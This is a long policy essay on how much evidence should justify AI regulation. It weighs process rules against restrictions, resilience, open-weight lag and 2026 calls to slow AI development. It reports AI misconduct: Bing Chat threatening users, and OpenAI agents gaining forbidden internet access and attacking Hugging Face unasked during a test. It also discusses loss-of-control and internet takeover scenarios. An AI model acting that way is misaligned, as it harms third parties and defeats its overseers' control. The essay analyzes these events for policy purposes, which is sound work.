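Companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, the chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report explaining them. Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to measure. For example, they can easily check whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but models that pass these checks may still show subtler prejudice. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns that a good benchmark score doesn't always mean reliable performance in the real world.

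Money may matter too. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study of a few prestigious universities that found 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their funding. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 statement hadn't listed their ties to AI businesses. The signatories later added a note that some affiliations were missing, but didn't say which. The 2025 follow-up does list outside positions.

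Some of these biases can lead people to overestimate danger. A company can gain by exaggerating how powerful its model is, and Hiscott reports a cynical theory that industry leaders stress the risks so that regulators will depend on them for guidance. Independent testing would correct errors in either direction, so the case for it doesn't depend on which error is larger. But the case against a high evidentiary standard would be weaker if the available evidence mostly overstated the danger, because demanding more evidence would then be a sensible correction.

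Some harms also leave no record until it is too late. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so that record was weak evidence of safety, yet it helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Because those warnings were evidence of danger before the explosion, *Challenger* is a good argument for counting technical warnings as evidence, as the California report does, but a weaker argument for acting when there are no such warnings.

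### The tobacco and fossil-fuel analogy

Casper and colleagues quote three statements against premature action, with the topic removed, and ask readers to guess the source of each. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer opposing drastic action on climate change, and the third is from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. Casper and colleagues argue that industries facing regulation have often funded biased research and then called for more research before anyone acts.

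The wording is strikingly similar, but people also ask for evidence when there is little of it. The historical examples, such as acid rain and the ozone layer, are all cases where the danger turned out to be real. To find out how often a demand for evidence is a delaying tactic, one would also have to count the cases where the feared harm never came, such as those on Casado's list.

The available evidence also differed. By 1965 doctors had been counting lung cancer patients for years, and the US surgeon general had concluded a year earlier that smoking caused the disease in men. Tobacco companies were disputing or hiding evidence of existing deaths, while Lofgren was writing about mass casualties that had not happened. Hiscott, who mostly accepts the comparison, acknowledges that some leading figures in AI, unlike tobacco companies, publicly emphasize the dangers of their own products.

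Ozone depletion is a closer parallel. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on how early researchers predicted the damage before anyone had detected it. The prediction gave people a reason to look for it. A scientist who warns about AI-assisted epidemics is in a similar position, except that ozone chemistry was much easier to model than the behavior of would-be terrorists.

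Fossil-fuel companies misled the public while their internal reports anticipated severe harm. AI developers may likewise hold the most important evidence. An OpenAI team, for example, saw agents gain forbidden internet access weeks before the Hugging Face breach. This is a strong reason to make companies disclose what they know, but a much weaker reason to ban their products, because nobody can tell in advance what undisclosed evidence would show.

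### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation, because such rules can improve that understanding.

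The earlier example of an official who could wait a year before deciding supports them. Waiting was worth 11.5 units to her, but only because of what she learned from the research. She should therefore accept losses of up to that much from a testing duty if the research wouldn't happen without it. A test that gave a less certain answer would be worth less.

They list fifteen measures of this kind, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine in full, while the United States and Britain had each adopted only one, a national AI institute. Most of the measures make developers write things down. Companies otherwise have a reason not to, because lawyers commonly warn them that a written record of a danger may be used against them in court.

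The distinction is also relevant to Newsom's complaint about size and cost. Bommasani and colleagues also objected in 2024 that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in European and American rules. Casper and colleagues reply that a badly chosen threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork if crossing it only requires a company to register. The same mistake could keep a harmless and useful model from the public if crossing the threshold blocks a release.

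But more paperwork doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to American regulators, describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. Process rules could make this worse if developers write most of the documents and officials lack the staff to check them. Independent assessments are therefore more valuable than most of the other measures on the list.

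### Burdens and slippery slopes

Critics object that even process rules are a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that these rules are generally much lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding work, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for the largest companies but a less convincing one for smaller companies, because an assessment that costs $2 million would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million model but 40% to that of a $5 million one. In *The Precautionary Empire*, published by a16z, McCune (2025) accuses policymakers of praising entrepreneurs while proposing laws that would stop them from competing.

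A spending threshold like the one in SB 1047 would exempt most small companies. It wouldn't help a large developer of open-weight models comply with a duty to monitor how people use them, because the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers. A strict monitoring duty could therefore come close to banning open-weight releases, even if companies that run their own models could comply routinely.

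Others fear that modest rules will lead to harsh ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if information from the modest rules persuaded lawmakers to go further, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. Their reply depends on lawmakers responding sensibly to what they learn, which a company may reasonably doubt.

Recent events give some support to both sides. Thirteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law, Congress was considering stricter proposals that would let the government block unsafe models. But the Hugging Face breach and other incidents had happened in between and may better explain those proposals. The harshest American restriction so far, the June 2026 order against Anthropic, relied on export controls and had no connection to SB 53, so avoiding process rules wouldn't have protected the company from it.

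### Licensing and other duties in between

Some duties don't fit neatly into either category. A licensing requirement makes the developer submit documents and follow a procedure, as process regulation does, but if officials can refuse the license, they also decide what the developer may release. One way to classify a duty is to ask whether the developer can go ahead when the test results are unclear or bad.

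| Duty | If results are unclear | If results show danger |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Developer may release | Developer may release |
| Publish an independent assessment | Developer may release | Developer may release, but the public knows |
| Write and follow a safety plan | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan |
| Wait a fixed period | Developer may release after the wait | Developer may release after the wait, unless another law prevents it |
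| Obtain a license | Officials may refuse | Officials may refuse |

Ignorance is a good reason to require reporting and assessment, since these duties produce information without blocking any model. It can't justify a licensing requirement in the same way, because officials could then block a model merely for having unclear test results. Anyone who proposes licensing therefore has to defend it as a restriction, with reasons to think that the danger outweighs the lost benefits.

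A fixed waiting period causes some delay but ends automatically, so it takes less evidence to justify than a licensing requirement does. It is useful only if someone tests the model during that period and has the power to act on the results.

As Mowshowitz describes it, SB 1047 belongs in the row for safety plans. It could have barred a company with a strict plan from releasing its own model, but might hardly have affected a company with a vague one. This helps explain why supporters saw it as little more than a requirement that companies keep their promises, while opponents saw it as a threat to the industry.

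### What the evidence of 2026 changed

The 2025 follow-up grouped AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control together as risks with partial evidence. A year and a half later, the evidence for the three looks very different.

**Cyberattacks.** In 2024 Casado wrote that talk of marginal risk rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". This is no longer true of hacking, because AISI has measured models taking over whole simulated networks, and agents have broken into real companies. Many critics of restrictions now use a different argument. During the June suspension, the security specialist Alex Stamos helped organize an open letter saying that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting software flaws. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that Mythos was probably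 the best model for finding bugs and was especially good at writing working attacks. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, calls it uncontroversial that language models can automate both attack and defense, and thinks the dispute is about which side gains more from a release.

Stamos and Saxe thus accept that the ability exists but doubt that restricting one model would help. Their argument is strong against an order aimed at a single company whose rivals sell something similar, but much weaker against a testing duty that applies to all of them. The Trump administration also changed its position. Mowshowitz writes in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that by May 2026 it was acknowledging, though very reluctantly, catastrophic risks and its own role in supervising frontier releases.

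Both camps can cite good evidence on biological weapons. AI clearly helped novices with computer-based biology problems, but the laboratory trial found no clear benefit. Someone who follows Bommasani and colleagues could reasonably say this doesn't justify a highly committal rule, such as a ban on every model that knows advanced biology. But the trial tested models that were already outdated when its results appeared, the kind of gap that worries Casper and colleagues. Both positions support requiring prompt new trials, and neither justifies waiting for an epidemic before acting.

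In 2026, AI agents attacked outside organizations without anyone asking them to, so the first steps of a loss-of-control scenario are no longer hypothetical. But we can't tell from these incidents how often such behavior would lead to a catastrophe. The marginal-risk standard, which compares the risk with and without AI, doesn't help much either, because all of this risk comes from AI.

In his essay, Casado gave internet worms, programs that spread from computer to computer, as an example of a new kind of threat that justified new policy. Agents that break into strangers' systems unasked arguably belong in the same class, so he might think these incidents justify new policy too. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated*, a conversation from after the essay but before the events of 2026, he recommended regulating how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. A rule on use would be hard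 to apply to the Hugging Face breach, because it happened during an internal test.

Scott Singer, who worked on the 2025 follow-up, also co-wrote the 2026 Carnegie study, which presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Casper and colleagues had asked for something similar, so the two camps now largely agree on process rules.

There is no agreement on how long ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules. Process rules work best when warning signs arrive early enough for officials to act on them. The Hugging Face breach was such a warning, but OpenAI identified its own agents' role only after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach publicly. If the first clear sign of a danger is a catastrophe, even a government that has collected evidence diligently will act too late.

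## What do restrictions cost, and can resilience replace them?

A government that can't count on an early warning can still prepare for the harm. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whichever system causes it. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records recovers faster from ransomware, whether or not the attackers used AI.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who regard probability estimates of AI catastrophe as meaningless, want governments to invest heavily in resilience and be wary of restricting AI companies. They argued this in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, responding to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had suggested that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

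### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Thompson didn't define "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan offer three marks of their own:

- The measure is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of anticipated harm rather than harm that has happened or been demonstrated.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
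- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but each mark it has raises the standard of justification, as does the existence of a less restrictive alternative. The export-control order against Anthropic came a month after the essay and had all three marks.

| Measure | Acts before demonstrated harm | Burdens someone other than the wrongdoer | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
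|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A licensing law for frontier models | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, mostly with paperwork | No |
| Voluntary federal cyber tests | Yes | Only if the company agrees | Partly, through an executive order |
| A law requiring DNA makers to screen orders | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. As a form of resilience, they recommend that companies that make DNA to order get better at checking whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. But a law requiring this would have the same two marks as a licensing law, since it would burden DNA companies before any AI-assisted attack had occurred. They are right that resilience doesn't burden AI companies, but it does burden others. Their marks therefore don't distinguish resilience from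 restriction. The better reason to prefer screening is that it burdens the public much less than losing access to a model would.

### Uranium, encryption and bomb-making instructions

Kapoor and Narayanan compare limits on who can have powerful AI to nuclear nonproliferation, which has required a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck because the main techniques are public and rival states can match the best models within months. To keep an AI ability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to models that run on companies' own servers. They ask anyone who favors extraordinary measures to say where the restrictions would stop.

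Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan consider American controls on chip exports a modest step but doubt the controls can keep dangerous abilities from spreading. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls as hardware and algorithms improve, so a shortage of chips can't keep that ability scarce for long. A shortage can still delay rivals in reaching each new level, which matters to people who mainly want to preserve a lead.

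Their main precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a "backdoor" that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also cite a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

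These cases are good evidence that officials can overreact to a new technology and underestimate its benefits, but they are weaker evidence about pathogens. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and a homemade bomb doesn't spread from one city to the next. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a contrasting case, in which terrorists' use of dynamite led Americans to accept much wider FBI surveillance.

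### Defenses that work against any attacker

When computer worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, governments didn't restrict access to the internet. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and repaired them faster. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding certain flaws, and that anyone could download these tools. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems.

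They accept that this transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage. They also accept that AI may again give attackers the advantage, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They want experts to run AI-assisted test attacks on these organizations and earn rewards for reporting flaws. Against biological attacks, they recommend tracking access to dangerous materials and screening DNA orders. These defenses would help even if the attacker never used AI.

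*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that drastic restrictions could make AI more dangerous. They call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, and as a tool that people can keep under control. If licensing left only a few models on the market, many products would depend on the same ones, and a single flaw would expose them all. Computer worms did so much damage in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Only the licensed companies' own researchers would have the access that some safety research requires. A country that relied on keeping models scarce would also be badly prepared if thieves leaked one.

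These are good objections to rules that reduce the number of models, but they apply only weakly to a filter on pathogen questions, which leaves the market unchanged. *AI as Normal Technology* still lists removing dangerous abilities from models among the measures that it predicts will, with limited exceptions, increase risk in the long run. It gives no measurements to support this.

The essay also recommends choosing policies that do no harm if their assumptions are wrong. It divides resilience policies into four groups and says three would help whatever AI turns out to be. Those three include protecting a free press, funding research, building early-warning systems and requiring developers to report incidents. The fourth includes promoting competition through open-weight releases, which the essay concedes could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The essay recommends pursuing the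 policies in this fourth group cautiously while preparing to change course. But an open-weight release can't be undone, so this group fits badly with the rule of choosing policies that do no harm if their assumptions are wrong.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

If a dangerous ability will soon be available in an open-weight model, restricting a closed model can only delay public access to that ability. Epoch AI estimated the delay by comparing the best open-weight model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, with the leading models of earlier dates. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, open-weight models were four months behind on average.

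This figure treats an open-weight model as having caught up once its score is no longer significantly lower than the closed model's. Requiring a higher score increases the lag to six months. By Epoch AI's main method, the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so there is no sign that open-weight models are closing the gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

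Open-weight models may lag closed ones by more than the four months Epoch AI estimates. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *how far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months. That correction could be too large, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse.

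The lag also depends partly on what closed developers do. Some rivals train their models on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. If open-weight developers rely on this, holding back a closed model slows them too, and the restriction gains more time than the measured lag suggests. Otherwise, they can keep working while the closed model is on hold. A developer that spends four months testing a model in private may then have lost most of its lead by the time it releases the model.

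### What defenders can do in four months

A restriction that only postpones attacks has limited value. In the earlier cyberattack example, AI added $110 million a year to expected damage. A four-month delay would avoid about $37 million of that damage, but only once. The benefit lasts only if defenders use the delay to make later attacks less likely to succeed.

Limited release is meant to give defenders time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software before the public had a similar model. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group.

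Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in the systems of 1,000 large companies and 1,000 hospitals, and criminals get an equally capable open-weight model four months later. If 20% of the companies still exposed fix their flaws each month, about 410 remain exposed when the criminals get their model. If only 3% of the hospitals still exposed do, about 885 remain exposed. The four-month delay therefore helps the companies much more than the hospitals.

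Doubling the delay to eight months would leave 784 hospitals exposed, while doubling the monthly repair rate to 6% would leave 781 exposed after four months. Money for hospital security could protect about as many hospitals as four more months of restriction, without keeping anyone from using the model. With no extra help, the hospitals would need about 29 months to do as well as the companies did in four.

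Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient, because many of the weakest defenders are outside such programs. They accept that limiting access might help for a short time. They disagree with supporters of limited release mainly about whether governments will prepare hospitals within that time.

### Where resilience falls short

Resilience also takes time and money. *AI as Normal Technology* repeats the complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing disasters such as pandemics. The 2026 essay says this is because resilience requires lawmakers, agencies and thousands of local organizations to work together, whereas one official can order a company to withdraw a model. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to improve ordinary policymaking, which would also help with future technologies. But an official deciding about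 a release this month has to consider the defenses that exist today, because planned defenses can't replace a restriction until someone has put them in place.

Some harms also can't be repaired. A company can restore its files after a cyberattack, but deaths in an epidemic are permanent, so defenses against epidemics must mainly prevent attacks or stop infections early. In the expert forecasts discussed earlier, AI raised the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Screening that stopped half of all attacks would lower that 1.5% to about 0.75%. A restriction that removed all of AI's help would instead lower it to 0.3%, but only until an open-weight model offered the same help. Using both would lower the chance to about 0.15%, and the screening would keep working after the restriction had failed.

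DNA screening does nothing to prevent loss of control. Other kinds of resilience help somewhat, because an AI agent that attacks other people's computers has to get past the same defenses as a criminal. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped OpenAI's agents. But defenders can't rely on those defenses if AI systems become much better at finding weaknesses than the people and tools protecting the target.

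Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk it discusses, by which it means that further research could show the true risk to be zero. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects to comparing AI with earlier inventions. It grants that past predictions of sudden change were often wrong, but argues that this reasoning would rule out every unprecedented change. It also argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about the technology. Still, it accepts that Kapoor and Narayanan's policy advice may be right for a different reason, that defenses must keep up with increasingly capable attackers.

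The incidents of summer 2026 weaken the claim that people can easily keep AI under control. They don't show that resilience failed, since the damage was small and the victims recovered. How easily victims could recover from the next incident depends on how much more capable the agents are by then.

### Delayed benefits, concentrated power and lost leads

The most common objection to slowing AI is that people will die waiting for its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) shares this concern, although he supports a slowdown. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

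If AI eventually led to treatments that saved a million lives a year, each month's delay to those treatments would lead to about 83,000 deaths. That is far more than the 12,000 extra deaths Righetti expects from AI-assisted bioterrorism in a whole year. A long, general halt would therefore be hard to justify by bioterrorism alone, if AI can deliver these treatments and the halt delays all of them by its full length. Supporters of such a halt would have to rely mainly on larger dangers, such as extinction.

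But nobody knows how large this loss is, and *AI as Normal Technology* says there is no reliable way to calculate it. The essay also expects AI's economic benefits to take decades to spread because organizations are slow to change how they work, which is a reason to think we would lose little from a short delay. If trials and hospital budgets hold up a treatment for years, getting a model three months later may not delay the treatment at all. We lose even less from narrow restrictions, such as the pathogen filter.

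A second objection is that rules will concentrate power in a few companies and the officials who supervise them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that big companies with many lawyers would write the rules. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, he also asks who would supervise officials with the power to shut AI down. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. A few companies already dominated frontier AI before any government licensed it, and laws such as SB 53 put their heaviest duties on the largest firms. The effect of a licensing system on competition would depend on its cost and whom it exempted.

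The third claimed drawback is that restrictions help less careful rivals, usually meaning China. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies didn't, the lead would probably disappear. A six-week stop would use up between 12% and 23% of it. These estimates assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on copying American models. The six-week estimate also assumes that delaying one training run by six weeks delays the whole company by six weeks, which may be a large overestimate.

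Finally, critics fear that emergency powers will outlast the emergency. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments would use each new technology to justify extending their control over research and publishing further. In the past, encryption controls ended, but the surveillance that followed dynamite attacks kept growing. The June 2026 order lasted less than three weeks, but the government kept the power to issue another. An expiry date and review by a judge would reduce this danger while still allowing some restrictions.

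### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

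The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this allowed people to sign without agreeing on how large the danger is. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but not that they favor using it now.

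OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to slow AI development to give society enough time to "harden". This argument supports both restriction and resilience, since it treats the slowdown as time to build defenses.

Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he gave no calculation for this forecast. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to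 the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying those models to make later ones safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

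President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Each government gave the other a reason not to slow down. Amodei notes that the White House has since taken a smaller step, setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

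David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, considers loss of control a legitimate worry but said in 2025 that companies were exaggerating it. In August 2026 he attacked plans for a body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for long lines. He predicted years of delay and a Chinese victory, according to Freedom Bunker's admiring profile, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He compared the body to the American regulators of drugs and aircraft, which do take years to approve some products. AI tests have so far been much faster. A run on AISI's hardest network takes hours or days. An understaffed regulator could still cause delays, so his objection is also a reason to fund one properly.

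### How much time would the proposals gain?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much AI progress would slow if Congress required the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants before a new model helps build later ones. He also estimated the slowdown from Anthropic's own measures. His central estimates are highly uncertain.

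| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all office work |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous abilities, probably a slight underestimate |

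The figure for the training run is small because research continues while the run is on hold. If the figure is right, Anthropic's delay did little for the world's safety but gave up very little of America's lead. A country acting alone can't gain much time without losing about as much of its lead. Amodei's extra year or two is longer than American companies' lead, which he puts at 6 to 12 months, so either China would have to slow down too or the United States would have to lengthen its lead. He favors tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

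Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than either and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

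Their dispute depends on how many years of research it would take to make very capable AI safe and whether China would accept and keep an agreement. Nobody has measured either. Someone can support Amodei's plan if they think the research needs one year, but if they think it needs ten, they have to hope for a treaty.

### Measures both camps accept

People who distrust restrictions and people who want a slowdown agree on many policies. Kapoor and Narayanan identify transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground. Their earlier essay adds incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more public expertise. Amodei wants companies to assess risks before training a new model, disclose serious incidents and submit to outside testing, and Lifland supports all of these. Stronger defenses for hospitals and better screening of DNA orders should also be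 acceptable to both camps, because they help whether AI is ordinary or extremely dangerous.

Testing before release is more contentious. Kapoor and Narayanan think voluntary tests could give defenders more time if officials run them well, but they worry about licensing. Amodei and Lifland want the government to be able to block a dangerous model, and Amodei would require a clear procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Sacks opposes both the tests and the power to block.

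Agreement hasn't yet led to much legislation. Kapoor and Narayanan complained in May that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps supported. By December, federal law still didn't require frontier developers to publish their safety practices, submit to audits or report incidents.
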